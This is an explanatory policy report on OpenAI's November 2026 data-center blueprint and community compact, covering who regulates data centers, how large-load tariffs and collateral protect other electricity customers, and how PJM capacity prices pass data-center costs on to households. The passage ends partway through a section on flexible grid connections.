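# OpenAI's Compute Campus Policy Blueprint: what it asks of governments that host AI data centers

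## What OpenAI published in November 2026 and whom it addresses

The Compute Campus Policy Blueprint is a set of proposals for government rules on AI data centers in the United States. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published it on November 5, 2026, alongside the National Community Compact, a separate list of promises about its own future sites. "Compute campus" is OpenAI's name for a large AI data center together with its power and cooling equipment, and "data center" means the same thing here.

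OpenAI announced the two documents in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, which begins by arguing for more computing capacity in the United States. OpenAI argues that this can lower the cost of delivering AI, give more people access to the tools and keep the country at the forefront of the technology. It adds that the communities that host data centers should have a clear say.

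### What an AI data center is and why it needs so much power

A data center is one or more buildings full of servers, storage and networking equipment. The largest, which the industry calls hyperscale, hold thousands of servers and often cover more than a million square feet, according to *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), Local Progress' guide for local officials who want to slow or stop their construction. An AI data center runs mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that specialize in doing many multiplications quickly and at the same time, according to USC's *Data centers guide* (2026). Multiplication is most of the work in training and running a language model.

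A data center's power demand depends on how many chips it has. One high-end GPU draws a kilowatt or more, roughly as much as an average American home. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and removing it takes more electricity. Data Center Frontier's *Inside NVIDIA's Vision for AI Factories* covers a 2025 keynote by Wade Vinson of Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, on sites with 100,000 or more GPUs that run at gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) scale. Vinson said that every future data center would be short of power and that a shortage limits what the owner can earn. Developers therefore care a great deal about how fast they can connect to the grid.

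OpenAI equates 1,000 megawatts with the average demand of roughly 700,000 households, more than Washington, D.C., and Boston combined, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026). That comes to about 1.4 kilowatts per household. The company's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, has a capacity of 3.2 gigawatts, according to Data Centre Magazine's profile of the project, *OpenAI*. At full load it would draw as much power as 2.2 million average households. These comparisons use average demand, but a home with air conditioning draws far more than 1.4 kilowatts on the hottest afternoon of the year, so a gigawatt covers fewer homes when the grid is short of power.

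OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* cites a projection that US data center capacity will pass 100 gigawatts by 2030. US power plants had a combined capacity of 1,251 gigawatts in September 2025, when OpenAI (2025) argued for faster construction, so the projected data centers would equal about 8 percent of that capacity.

### Who decides what

A data center developer in the United States must get permission from several authorities, each of which controls a different part of the project.

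Cities, counties and townships decide whether a data center can be built. Local officials control zoning and building permits, and they can attach conditions on things like noise. In many places they also run the water system and can offer property tax relief. Local Progress argues that developers count on getting these approvals before anyone has had time to assess the risks, and that stricter local procedures can change their plans. The group opposes the buildout, but it describes local power fairly. A state legislature can still narrow that power.

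In most of the country, a regulated utility delivers electricity, and a state utility commission approves what the utility builds and what it charges customers. If a utility spends $300 million on substations and lines for one data center, the commission decides how much the data center pays and how much is added to everyone else's bills. City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives mostly set their own rates without the commission's approval. State legislatures write the laws that the commissions apply and grant the state sales tax exemptions that many developers seek.

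The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission (the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances) and the wholesale market in which generators sell power to utilities. It also approves the rules of the regional grid operators. FERC doesn't have this authority over most of Texas, because the state's main grid has few links to other grids.

Large data centers strain this division of labor. States have traditionally regulated how retail customers connect to the grid, but a customer that needs a gigawatt connects to the transmission system, which FERC regulates. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that FERC has demanded that grid operators justify or reform their procedures for connecting large power users. It also reports that a permitting bill in the Senate would explicitly allow states to require data centers to limit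 their power use at certain times as a condition of connecting to the grid.

Congress has authority over all of this where federal law applies. It writes the tax code, including any credits for clean electricity, and sets FERC's powers and the federal rules for permits. A company that wants new rules on electricity bills, secrecy, tax breaks and power lines therefore has to approach every level of government at once.

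### The compact: what OpenAI promises for its own sites

The compact contains commitments by OpenAI alone. Itemized accounts of it appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) and in the work of two reporters, Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, and Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI turns on the charm after voters turned on data centers*. By these accounts OpenAI promises to:

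- pay the full cost of the electricity and the grid infrastructure that each campus needs;
- provide financial assurance (collateral, such as a letter of credit) before major spending begins, to protect other customers if a project shrinks, stalls or dies;
- reduce a campus's power draw when demand on the grid is especially high;
- write a water plan for each site, with a preference for closed-loop or low-water cooling;
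- publish each site's water and electricity consumption;
- publish construction plans and noise projections before construction starts, and independent noise studies before operations begin and every year after that;
- refrain from requiring public officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), apart from narrow protections for security, trade secrets and competitively sensitive information;
- publish expected job numbers, work with unions and training providers, and report each year on hiring and apprenticeships;
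- invest over the long term in priorities that residents help to choose;
- write a local compact, a public document with terms specific to the site, for every campus, and involve residents while plans can still change;
- name a local contact for the life of the campus and publish annual progress reports.

Deutscher notes that OpenAI had already committed in January to pay for its electricity and grid upgrades, and treats the financial assurances as an addition to that pledge.

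The compact covers only future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates, which excludes most of the sites people associate with the company. In January, OpenAI's *Stargate Community* listed projects in Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Saline Township in Michigan, and Port Washington and Mount Pleasant in Wisconsin, the last of them with Microsoft. (Stargate is OpenAI's program for building computing capacity.) At Saline, where opponents held a protest in July 2026, the developer is Related Digital, which is building for Oracle and OpenAI. On a plain reading, Saline gets nothing from the compact, so its residents have to rely on the January pledge, whatever the developer agreed to locally, and the regulators.

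A utility tariff or a condition in a building permit stays in force until the regulator changes it, and a breach has legal consequences, but a company can revise its own published commitments whenever it likes unless it also writes them into a contract. OpenAI concedes part of this point. According to EconoTimes, it argues that voluntary commitments need the support of federal, state and local rules.

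### The blueprint: what OpenAI asks of governments

The blueprint covers those rules, which would apply to every developer, whoever owns the site, but only where a government adopts them. The table below sorts the recommendations by the level of government that could act on them. EconoTimes links the requests on transmission and clean electricity to Congress, and the request on financial assurance to state utility commissions. The other rows follow the division of powers described above.

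| Level of government | What OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| Congress | Speed up upgrades to the transmission system. Restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity. |
| FERC and state utility commissions | Make grid connections easier for campuses that can safely reduce consumption when power is scarce. Offer incentives for cutting demand at times of peak stress. |
| State legislatures and utility commissions | Require data center developers to cover their electricity costs. Require large customers to provide financial assurance that protects everyone else on the grid. |
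| State and local governments | Limit developers' use of NDAs with public officials. Require public reporting on water, energy, noise and hiring. |
| State and local governments that grant tax incentives | Publish the terms. Attach measurable commitments. Recover the benefit when a developer falls short (a clawback). |
| None (addressed to developers and employers) | Share purchasing plans early, so that local suppliers can compete. Use hiring forecasts to help train residents. |

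Much of the table would require every developer to do what OpenAI promised in the compact, including paying electricity costs, providing financial assurance, limiting NDAs and reporting publicly. The two requests to Congress have no counterpart in the compact because no company can deliver them by itself. They would help OpenAI directly, as would easier grid connections, since OpenAI already says it will build campuses that can cut their demand. In effect, the company is offering to accept conditions that would also bind its competitors, in return for faster access to power.

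Competitors may mind less than expected. Deutscher points out that Google pledged on the same day to cover the full electricity costs of a planned $17 billion data center in Wyoming, along with the related grid upgrades, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in February. A legal requirement would mostly burden developers that have not promised to pay. It would also make existing promises harder to take back, which is probably the more valuable effect for a host community because data centers last a long time and a company's priorities can change.

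### The timing

OpenAI released the blueprint two days after the November 3 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress and voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026) noted that many of the winning Democrats had voiced concern about data centers.

OpenAI had planned to publish around then whatever the result. On November 1, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, that the company would begin a policy and publicity campaign right after the vote. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and his team had been collecting proposals since August, "some new and some repackaged". The four themes were data centers, mandatory safeguards for the most powerful AI systems, economic opportunity, and international cooperation.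 On data centers, OpenAI planned to offer compacts to communities and propose state legislation that would give people "a meaningful say" in how projects are built and what benefits they bring. The intended audience was the new Congress and the 2028 presidential candidates. On November 2, OpenAI announced its Grid Protectors Program, under which future campuses would cut their demand when the grid is under strain.

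After the vote the company gave two accounts of its motives. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*, reported for Engadget that OpenAI said the pledges were in the works before Americans voted. Lehane, in a LinkedIn post that Sataua quotes, said voters had made their concerns clear and "we need to listen and respond with concrete action". The Axios column supports the first account, because it outlined the compacts and the state legislation two days before the polls closed. The backlash may still have played a part. VandeHei and Allen wrote that OpenAI hoped to stem an opposition that was already nationwide and bipartisan, and the company had good reason to expect election results unfavorable to data centers. Lehane's post seems to present finished work as a response to those results.

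### The dispute over the name

OpenAI meant the phrase "AI compute campuses" as a contrast with "legacy data centers", and VandeHei and Allen called it an "intentionally provocative rebranding effort". According to Sataua, OpenAI argues in the blueprint that the name reflects an economic role beyond the buildings, because specialized equipment and regular hardware upgrades can create lasting demand for skilled workers and local suppliers. A spokesperson told Sataua that the goal was lasting local jobs and economic development, "with communities having a say in how they're built".

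Critics think calling the sites campuses oversells them. "A campus implies a university, not a warehouse," the brand strategist Allen Adamson told Sataua. He questioned what residents would make of the term when the site houses servers and power equipment rather than AI researchers. He compared the change with Facebook renaming itself Meta, which he said left it a social media company. He said a new name works best after the product has improved. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, expected the term to confuse residents at first and then make no difference, because they would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their energy costs.

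The dispute over the word depends on how much work a data center provides after construction ends. The evidence tends to support the critics. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is broadly sympathetic to building more data centers. Its *Powering Innovation* nonetheless found that they produce fewer short-term spillovers than factories, because they employ relatively few workers in operation and have shorter local supply chains. OpenAI's point about hardware upgrades is a possible answer, since AI chips age quickly and somebody has to install the replacements, but those installers may not live nearby.

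OpenAI does not use the new name consistently either. In an August 2026 statement on its project in Pike County, Ohio, it still called the site a data center. The company was already using the word "campus" in May 2025, when its *Response to Department of Energy* described the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, as a "supercomputing campus".

### What OpenAI asked for before

The November blueprint is a recent addition to a series that began in 2024, when OpenAI released an "infrastructure blueprint for the US" with five proposals. OpenAI argued that they would raise productivity and speed up technology development, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI’s new policy blueprint for AI imagines a role for government*. Lehane presented the 2024 paper at a CSIS seminar. Its central idea was the AI Economic Zone, an area where a state would speed up permits and approvals for data centers and for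 the wind farms, solar arrays and dormant nuclear reactors that could power them. In return, part of the computing power would go to local uses, as Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI economic zones for data center permitting* reports. According to VKTR's *How could the US AI infrastructure blueprint by OpenAI work*, OpenAI also proposed a National Transmission Highway Act to modernize power lines, fiber connections and pipelines.

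In 2025 the company shifted its focus to federal money and competition with China. Its requests to the Department of Energy in May included the use of federal land, long-term federal contracts to buy computing and clean power, wider tax credits and a dedicated loan facility for AI supercomputers, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Urges Federal Land Use for AI Infrastructure in DOE Proposal*. In a June paper, OpenAI (2025) presented Stargate as a $500 billion investment that would protect national security, and reported that it had reviewed hundreds of proposed sites in more than 20 states. In the September paper, OpenAI introduced the term "electron gap" and wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. In an October letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, OpenAI (2025) asked for a national target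 of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year.

In these proposals, host communities were mainly beneficiaries. The communities would get jobs, a share of the computing power and a part in national renewal, while governments removed obstacles. In January 2026 OpenAI began to describe its own obligations to these communities. In the Stargate Community pledge, it promised to pay its own way on energy and fit its plans to each site. AI News' *OpenAI Details Community-Focused Plans for Stargate AI Infrastructure Campuses* describes this arrangement, which is a precursor to the local compact. The pledge also included training centers called OpenAI Academies, and OpenAI cited at least $175 million that its partners would invest in infrastructure upgrades and water restoration in Wisconsin. In August it promised yearly reports on the Ohio project and a community compact for that site.

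By then, OpenAI was no longer short of commitments for capacity. In April, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. It was also moving, as Geman reports, from using partners' sites to building its own, just as the backlash over electricity demand began to threaten the industry's expansion. A company that needs zoning approval from a county board gains more by addressing electricity bills than by arguing about Chinese power plants.

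The November blueprint renews OpenAI's earlier requests by asking Congress for transmission and clean electricity. It also makes a new request, much of it directed at the states, that governments impose duties on developers, including OpenAI. On the safety of AI models, however, OpenAI prefers federal law to state law. Its June 2026 *Public policy agenda* called for a comprehensive federal framework and, once that was in place, for federal law to override state laws on the same frontier safety risks.

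## Making data centers pay the electricity costs they cause

OpenAI wants state utility commissions to make very large customers cover the additional costs they create and provide financial assurance that protects everyone else if a project falls through. Deutscher gives new overhead power lines as an example of the costs OpenAI has itself promised to pay. Many states already have similar rules. CoBank, a lender to rural electric cooperatives, cites a database with 53 large-load tariffs (rates and contract terms that apply only to very large customers) that utilities proposed or regulators approved for 2025. OpenAI is therefore mostly asking states to extend an existing practice. How much a household gains depends on which costs the commission counts and on details such as contract length and collateral size.

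### How a utility's spending reaches a household's bill

A commission sets rates in two steps. It first decides how much money the utility needs in a year, which regulators call the revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed return)

The rate base is the value of the lines, substations and other equipment that customers have not yet paid off. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a substation with a 40-year life, and the commission allows a 7 percent return. In the first year customers pay $2.5 million in depreciation and about $7 million in return, plus taxes. The payments shrink as the substation ages but continue for decades. A commission can refuse to let a utility recover money it spent carelessly, but if the substation looked necessary when the utility built it, the cost usually stays in rates even after the customer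 who needed it has gone.

The commission then divides the revenue requirement among classes of customers, such as households, small businesses and industry. Under the principle of cost causation, each class should pay the costs its members cause. Fuel costs depend on how many kilowatt-hours a class uses, and metering and billing costs depend on how many customers it has. Transmission line costs depend mostly on demand at the busiest hours, because the utility has to size the lines for those hours. Much of this is open to argument. For example, if the formula for dividing transmission costs counts only a few peak hours a year, a factory that shuts down in those hours can avoid much of the cost of the lines it uses the rest of the time.

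A new campus can raise or lower other customers' bills. For example, a utility with $1 billion a year in fixed costs and 10,000 MW of peak demand has an average fixed cost of $100,000 per megawatt. Suppose a new 1,000 MW campus pays the same rate per megawatt as everyone else. If serving it adds $60 million a year, the average falls to about $96,400 and the other customers save 3.6 percent. If serving it adds $200 million, the average rises to about $109,100 and they pay 9.1 percent more. Their bills stay the same if it adds $100 million, which is the existing average of $100,000 for each of the campus's 1,000 MW. A campus will probably lower other people's bills if its part of the grid has spare capacity, but may well raise them if it needs a new high-voltage line.

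This arithmetic holds only if the campus opens and stays. If it doesn't, the unpaid cost of the equipment built for it becomes a stranded cost. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) quotes definitions of the term from when states were opening their electricity markets to competition and utilities feared they could no longer recover what they had spent on old plants. One definition notes that the utility will try to collect the money from its remaining customers.

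### The parts of a large-load tariff

Ohio has the best-documented tariff. AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and other parts of the state, had stopped connecting new data centers because requests had overwhelmed it. In May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for special terms for data centers, and PUCO (2025) announced in July 2025 that it had approved them. The terms took effect on July 23, 2025, and apply to new data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more, according to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*.

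The tariff puts data centers in their own rate class, so the commission can set conditions for them without affecting steel mills or hospitals. A separate class needs a justification because utilities may not discriminate between similar customers. In its order, PUCO said that data centers bring "a different type of risk, as well as an increased amount of risk" (quoted in EPRI, an electric power research institute, 2025).

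Before AEP Ohio builds anything, the developer pays between $10,000 and $100,000 for a study of what it would take to serve the site. The developer then signs an agreement to reimburse all of the utility's construction costs if it cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months. That obligation ends when the project is complete, and the utility then depends on the monthly bill to recover its money. Some other utilities ask the customer to pay for dedicated equipment at the start, which leaves much less of the utility's money at risk if the customer leaves.

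The monthly bill includes a minimum demand charge. A customer pays for at least 85 percent of its highest demand in the past 11 months or for a set share of its contracted capacity, whichever is greater. That share rises with size. It is 64 percent (19.25 MW) for a 30 MW data center and reaches its maximum of 85 percent at about 117 MW, so a campus on OpenAI's scale would pay for at least 85 percent of its contracted capacity. The law firm Vorys puts the minimum under the previous tariff at 65 percent.

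The contract covers a ramp period of up to four years and the eight years after it. During the ramp the customer may commit to less than its final capacity, starting at 50 percent in the first year and rising to 90 percent in the fourth. The maximum of twelve years is longer than the two to five years that servers last but shorter than the 30 years that transmission and distribution upgrades may last, according to Climate XChange's *Electricity Affordability and Reliability* (2026), a set of policy tools for states.

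A customer can leave early only after five years have passed since the ramp, and must then pay an exit fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges. With a four-year ramp, the earliest exit from a twelve-year contract comes after year nine, when the customer still owes three years of minimum charges. The exit fee equals that amount, so leaving early does not reduce the minimum charges the customer pays.

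A promise to pay minimum charges is only as reliable as the company that makes it. Developers often set up a separate company for each project, which may own little else. AEP Ohio therefore requires a guarantee or collateral equal to 50 percent of the minimum charges over the whole contract. A customer is exempt if it has a credit rating of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and holds more than ten times the required amount in cash. A financially stronger sponsor can also co-sign. In practice, this spares the richest technology companies but burdens newer ones and the developers who build for them. *Balancing Risk and Growth* (2025), by the consulting firm E3, warns against making such rules too strict. It recommends that developers offer flexible alternatives for credit, and that utilities treat credit policy as both a safeguard and a way to support responsible growth.

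Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, chose similar terms. According to EPRI, the state's largest utility, Dominion, proposed a rate class in 2025 with a 25 MW threshold, a 14-year minimum contract and an exit fee based on the minimum monthly charge. Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved the class that November, to start in January 2027, with minimum charges of 85 percent of contracted demand for transmission and distribution and 60 percent for generation. Ohio's tariff has no minimum charge for generation because AEP Ohio delivers power but does not own the power plants. Dominion does own plants, so it risks building one for a campus that never opens.

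Tariffs that share these parts can still produce very different bills. E3's *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (2026) calculated the annual bill for a hypothetical 25 MW data center under a range of tariffs, using the same two patterns of demand each time. The bills differed materially because the tariffs had different demand charges, energy charges, minimum bills and exposure to wholesale prices. Some of this variation reflects the fact that it costs more to serve a customer in some places than in others. It also means that a state can appear to follow OpenAI's recommendation by adopting a large-load tariff that doesn't charge very much.

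### What the terms do for a 1,000 MW campus

Suppose that equipment for a 1,000 MW campus costs the utility $60 million a year for 15 years, or $900 million in all, ignoring inflation and financing details. The utility charges $60,000 a year per megawatt, which recovers the whole cost if the campus uses all the capacity it requested.

The campus turns out to need only 500 MW. If it pays only for what it uses, it pays $30 million a year and other customers pay the remaining $30 million. With an 85 percent minimum charge, it pays for 850 MW, or $51 million a year, and other customers pay $9 million. Over 15 years, the minimum charge cuts other customers' share from $450 million to $135 million.

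The last $9 million comes from how the utility set its price. A commission could eliminate it by setting the price at about $70,600 per megawatt, so that 850 MW would recover the full $60 million. A campus running at full capacity would then pay $10.6 million a year more than its equipment costs, and the commission could credit that amount to other customers.

Suppose the campus closes after year five with $600 million of equipment costs left to pay, and no other customer takes over the equipment. The table shows who would pay under different terms.

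| Terms | Utility collects after the closure | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for use only | $0 | $600 million |
| Exit fee of three years' minimum charges, paid in full | $153 million | $447 million |
| Minimum charges for all 15 years, customer can pay | $510 million | $90 million |
| Minimum charges for all 15 years, customer is bankrupt, no financial assurance | $0 | $600 million |
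| Same, with collateral for half of the 15 years' minimum charges | $382.5 million | $217.5 million |
| Collateral for all remaining equipment costs | $600 million | $0 |

In a bankruptcy, a strict contract without collateral protects other customers no better than no contract, except that the utility might recover something as a creditor, probably years later. The size of the collateral matters just as much, and so does how it changes over time. If the utility releases collateral as the campus pays its bills, always holding half of what remains to be paid, it has $255 million when the campus closes, and other customers pay $345 million.

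The AEP Ohio contract would leave more of this cost uncovered than the 15-year contract in the example. Suppose the 85 percent applies to each year's contracted capacity. A campus that takes the slowest ramp, never needs more power than the minimum it must pay for and leaves after twelve years would then meet the contract's terms while paying about $553 million of the $900 million. Of the remaining $347 million, $180 million is for the three years after the contract ends. A commission could cover that $180 million by requiring a longer contract, or by having the campus pay for its equipment before the utility builds it.

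Another company may take over a failed data center's connection, which would help protect other customers. An empty site with a gigawatt of grid capacity is valuable in a region short of power, and AEP Ohio lets a customer transfer up to a quarter of its contracted capacity to another data center. But data centers are most likely to fail in large numbers when demand for AI computing is lower than expected, and then few companies might want their connections. Climate XChange warns of an overbuilt industry for this reason. Financial assurance has to cover that case in particular, so a commission should set the amount without counting on a replacement customer.

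### What happened in Ohio

Demand for connections fell sharply after the tariff took effect. E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* reports that AEP Ohio previously had 50 customers asking for a total of 30,000 MW, roughly three times New York City's peak demand. According to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), developers with about 13,000 MW of projects paid for a study under the tariff, but they signed contracts for only 5,642 MW after seeing the service plans and financial obligations. An AEP Ohio director told E&E News that the rules separated real projects from "tire kickers".

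The first of these steps is more revealing. Developers dropped 17,000 MW of requests when the utility asked them to pay for a study, even though a study costs at most $100,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large data center. The fee was probably not the only reason, since developers also knew by then what terms would follow. Still, many of them must have invested very little in those sites. Developers commonly ask several utilities for power and build where they get it first, so some of the dropped Ohio projects may have been only backups.

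The Ohio Manufacturers' Association thinks the fall is mostly an illusion. Its president, Ryan Augsburger, said that AEP Ohio gave the 30 GW figure to the media but never used it for planning. A presentation to the regional grid operator by AEP Ohio's parent company, AEP (2025), partly supports this. In September 2025 AEP counted only the 13.0 GW of projects that had requested a study, multiplied that by the tariff's 85 percent, and added 11.1 GW to its forecast. By the same method, the contracts developers later signed would add 4.8 GW. The tariff therefore removed much doubtful demand from the planning figures, but a fairer measure of the improvement is a fall from 11.1 to 4.8 GW, and only if AEP lowered its forecast accordingly. Augsburger said in early 2026 that it had not.

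Before PUCO approved the tariff, AEP Ohio had signed 12,219 MW of data center contracts, more than two-thirds of the roughly 18,000 MW now under contract. AEP Ohio exempts those customers from the tariff, although it says their status could change in a pending rate case. Other states that follow OpenAI's advice will also have to decide whether new rules apply to data centers that already have contracts.

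The new terms have not driven large projects away. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reported in October that contracted large loads across AEP's utilities had grown 22 percent, to 84 GW, mainly because of one 10.4 GW data center in Ohio. That site alone is nearly twice the size of everything developers signed for in the tariff's first round. PUCO has also had to add a rule to protect other large customers from higher rates. Since August 2026, data centers have had to notify AEP Ohio before they increase their electricity use, according to *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (The Times Leader, 2026).

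Technology companies opposed the tariff. In October 2024, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data center business, an industry coalition and a manufacturers' energy group signed a rival settlement. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the state's consumer advocate, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, signed the one that PUCO adopted. The Consumers' Counsel wrote in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the technology companies' version would have shifted more costs onto residential bills. OpenAI signed neither settlement. Its recommendation now puts it closer to the consumer advocate than to its competitors, at least until a commission proposes specific numbers.

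The manufacturers took their objections to the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that AEP Ohio had singled out one industry on the basis of speculation. *Data Center Tariff Undermines Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the tariff a long-term loss for the state and predicts that it will leave households paying for infrastructure. That could happen if the tariff scared off campuses that are cheap to serve, since the remaining customers would have to cover the grid's fixed costs without them. For now, the 10.4 GW contract makes it hard to believe that the tariff is scaring campuses off.

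### Have data centers raised household bills?

The effect of data centers on household electricity bills depends on the region and on the part of the bill. Neuman (2026), in *AI data centers*, reported for NPR that it is difficult to determine how much residential customers pay for data centers or benefit from them. A household's bill combines the costs of power plants, fuel, wires and state programs, and rates often change years after the spending that caused the change. To isolate the effect of data centers, a researcher has to estimate what the bill would have been without them.

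A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that average retail electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in US states where demand grew more. This would be expected on a grid with spare capacity, where new customers help pay for existing lines. But the average price covers businesses as well as households, and it can fall simply because large customers on low rates buy a bigger share of the power. The study period also ended before a jump in capacity prices reached customers in the PJM region in June 2025.

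PJM Interconnection operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio, Virginia and New Jersey, and in Washington, D.C. It pays power plants for capacity, which is the ability to supply power when demand peaks, separately from what they earn for the electricity they generate. Utilities and other suppliers pass the cost on to customers. Wholesale power in the region cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54 percent from $43.5 billion the year before, according to Utility Dive (2026). Fuel prices and weather also affect that total, so the increase alone is weak evidence of data centers' effect on costs.

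Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, has made the most direct estimate. It calculated what capacity would have cost without existing and forecast data centers and compared that with what PJM paid. By this method, data centers accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent, of the region's wholesale price from January through July 2026, Utility Dive (2026) reported. If that cost were passed on fully and evenly, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 a month for it. The true figure could be higher because the estimate leaves out any effect on transmission or the price of electricity itself, though local effects on distribution costs could offset some of it. The effect on individual bills will vary by state, utility and customer, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026).

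The two findings are compatible. Data centers can lower the average cost of wires, as they may have done in many states up to 2024, and still raise the price of capacity wherever demand grows faster than supply. The evidence of an increase is strong for PJM, but the $9.40 figure doesn't generalize to the rest of the country, because many other regions have no capacity market and some still have spare power.

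### The costs that a tariff can miss

Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* that state tariffs and a pledge by major AI companies form a viable framework for shielding other customers, if state governments enforce it. PJM's capacity prices are a problem for this view because an increase in them can't be traced to a particular customer as easily as the cost of a substation, which a large-load tariff can assign to a campus because the utility knows why it built it.

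PJM buys capacity in an auction, usually years ahead. Power plant owners offer capacity, customers offer to cut their demand, and PJM buys enough to cover forecast peak demand plus a reserve. Every seller receives the same price, set where supply meets demand. In July 2026 PJM bought 138,318 MW at $325 per megawatt per day, which comes to $16.4 billion for the year that starts in June 2028. At the 2024/25 price, the same capacity would have cost less than $1.5 billion.

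| Year of delivery | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Monitor's estimate of the data center share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The prices come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), which lists a price of $28.92 for the year before the table begins. RTO Insider reported the estimate for the first auction. Utility Dive reported the estimate for the last auction and a total of $29.4 billion for all four, which is 46 percent of what PJM's customers will pay. The 2026/27 figures are derived from the monitor's other totals.

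A price cap has limited how much extra demand could raise prices in the recent auctions, so the shrinking numbers in the last column do not mean that data centers matter less. Monitoring Analytics (2026) calculated that the 2026/27 auction would have cost another $3.2 billion without the cap. When the price is at the cap, more demand mostly makes the region's power supply less reliable. PJM fell about 210 MW short of its reserve target for 2026/27 and about 6,520 MW short for 2027/28.

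Because every seller receives the same price, a campus can pay its entire bill and still raise what other customers pay. At $325 per megawatt-day, a 1,000 MW campus would pay roughly $119 million a year for capacity. If the price were below the cap and the campus's arrival raised it by $10, the region's other customers would pay about $500 million a year more, mostly to power plants that already exist. OpenAI's recommendation calls for the campus to cover the additional costs it creates, so a commission that required it to pay only its own bill would leave most of the total to other customers.

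A good tariff can reduce some of these costs indirectly by lowering the demand forecast. Of the $6.5 billion in data center costs in the auction for 2027/28, about $6.2 billion came from data centers that nobody had built yet, according to Utility Dive. Some may never open, but customers will still have paid to reserve power for them. If every state in the region made developers pay for studies and sign binding contracts, and if utilities reported only the contracted demand to PJM, the forecast would be smaller and the price might fall. The manufacturers in Ohio want independent reviews of the forecasts for the same reason. These measures would not reduce the cost of campuses that do get built, and PJM expects many of them. Its forecast of the summer peak rises from 156 GW in 2026 to 222 GW in 2036.

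For real campuses, the monitor has proposed that new data centers either bring their own generation or have PJM buy capacity for them separately, under 15-year contracts, BTW Media reports. Either way, their demand would stay out of the common auction and no longer raise the price for everyone else. Long contracts might also encourage investors to build new power plants. New Jersey's investigators found that investors hesitate because they don't know how many data centers will be built or how PJM will change its rules, and a 15-year contract would remove some of that uncertainty. It would not remove the obstacles outside the market that the investigators also blame for the slow growth in supply.

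A state commission cannot impose such a system by itself, since FERC approves PJM's rules, but it can find out how much its own residents are paying. In *Cost Causation*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recommends that states make data centers fund independent studies of whether higher capacity prices reach other customers and whether those customers are paying for construction before a campus comes online. The institute cites a California law, SB 57, that directs the state's commission to assess how costs could shift to other customers.

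## Grid connections, transmission lines and clean electricity

Three of OpenAI's recommendations are meant to add usable power, whereas a better tariff only changes who pays for it. Grid operators and regulators would make it easier to connect campuses that can safely cut their demand, and Congress would speed up transmission upgrades and restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity. Easier connections could help soonest because they use equipment that already exists. But when OpenAI launched its Grid Protectors Program, it noted that flexibility cannot replace investment in new supply and transmission, Newsroom America reported.

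### Why most grids have room for most of the year

Demand for electricity peaks on a few very hot afternoons or very cold mornings. Utilities need enough power plants and lines for those hours, plus a reserve in case something breaks, and much of that equipment sits idle the rest of the time. Average demand was about 53 percent of peak demand across the large US grids that Duke University researchers studied in 2025.

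When a campus asks for an ordinary connection, the utility's engineers model the busiest hours with the campus at full load and check whether the grid would still work if a major line or power plant failed. If it wouldn't, the campus has to wait for upgrades, even if the problem lasts only a few hours a year. With a flexible connection, the campus agrees to cut its demand in those hours, so the engineers can model it at the lower level.

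OpenAI plans a 3,200 MW campus in Georgia, and Georgia Power may cut deliveries to it by 1,000 MW. Suppose the grid had 2,400 MW to spare at its peak. The utility would be 800 MW short of meeting the campus's full demand. If the campus reduced its demand by 1,000 MW on request, it would need only 2,200 MW at the peak, and the grid would have 200 MW left over.

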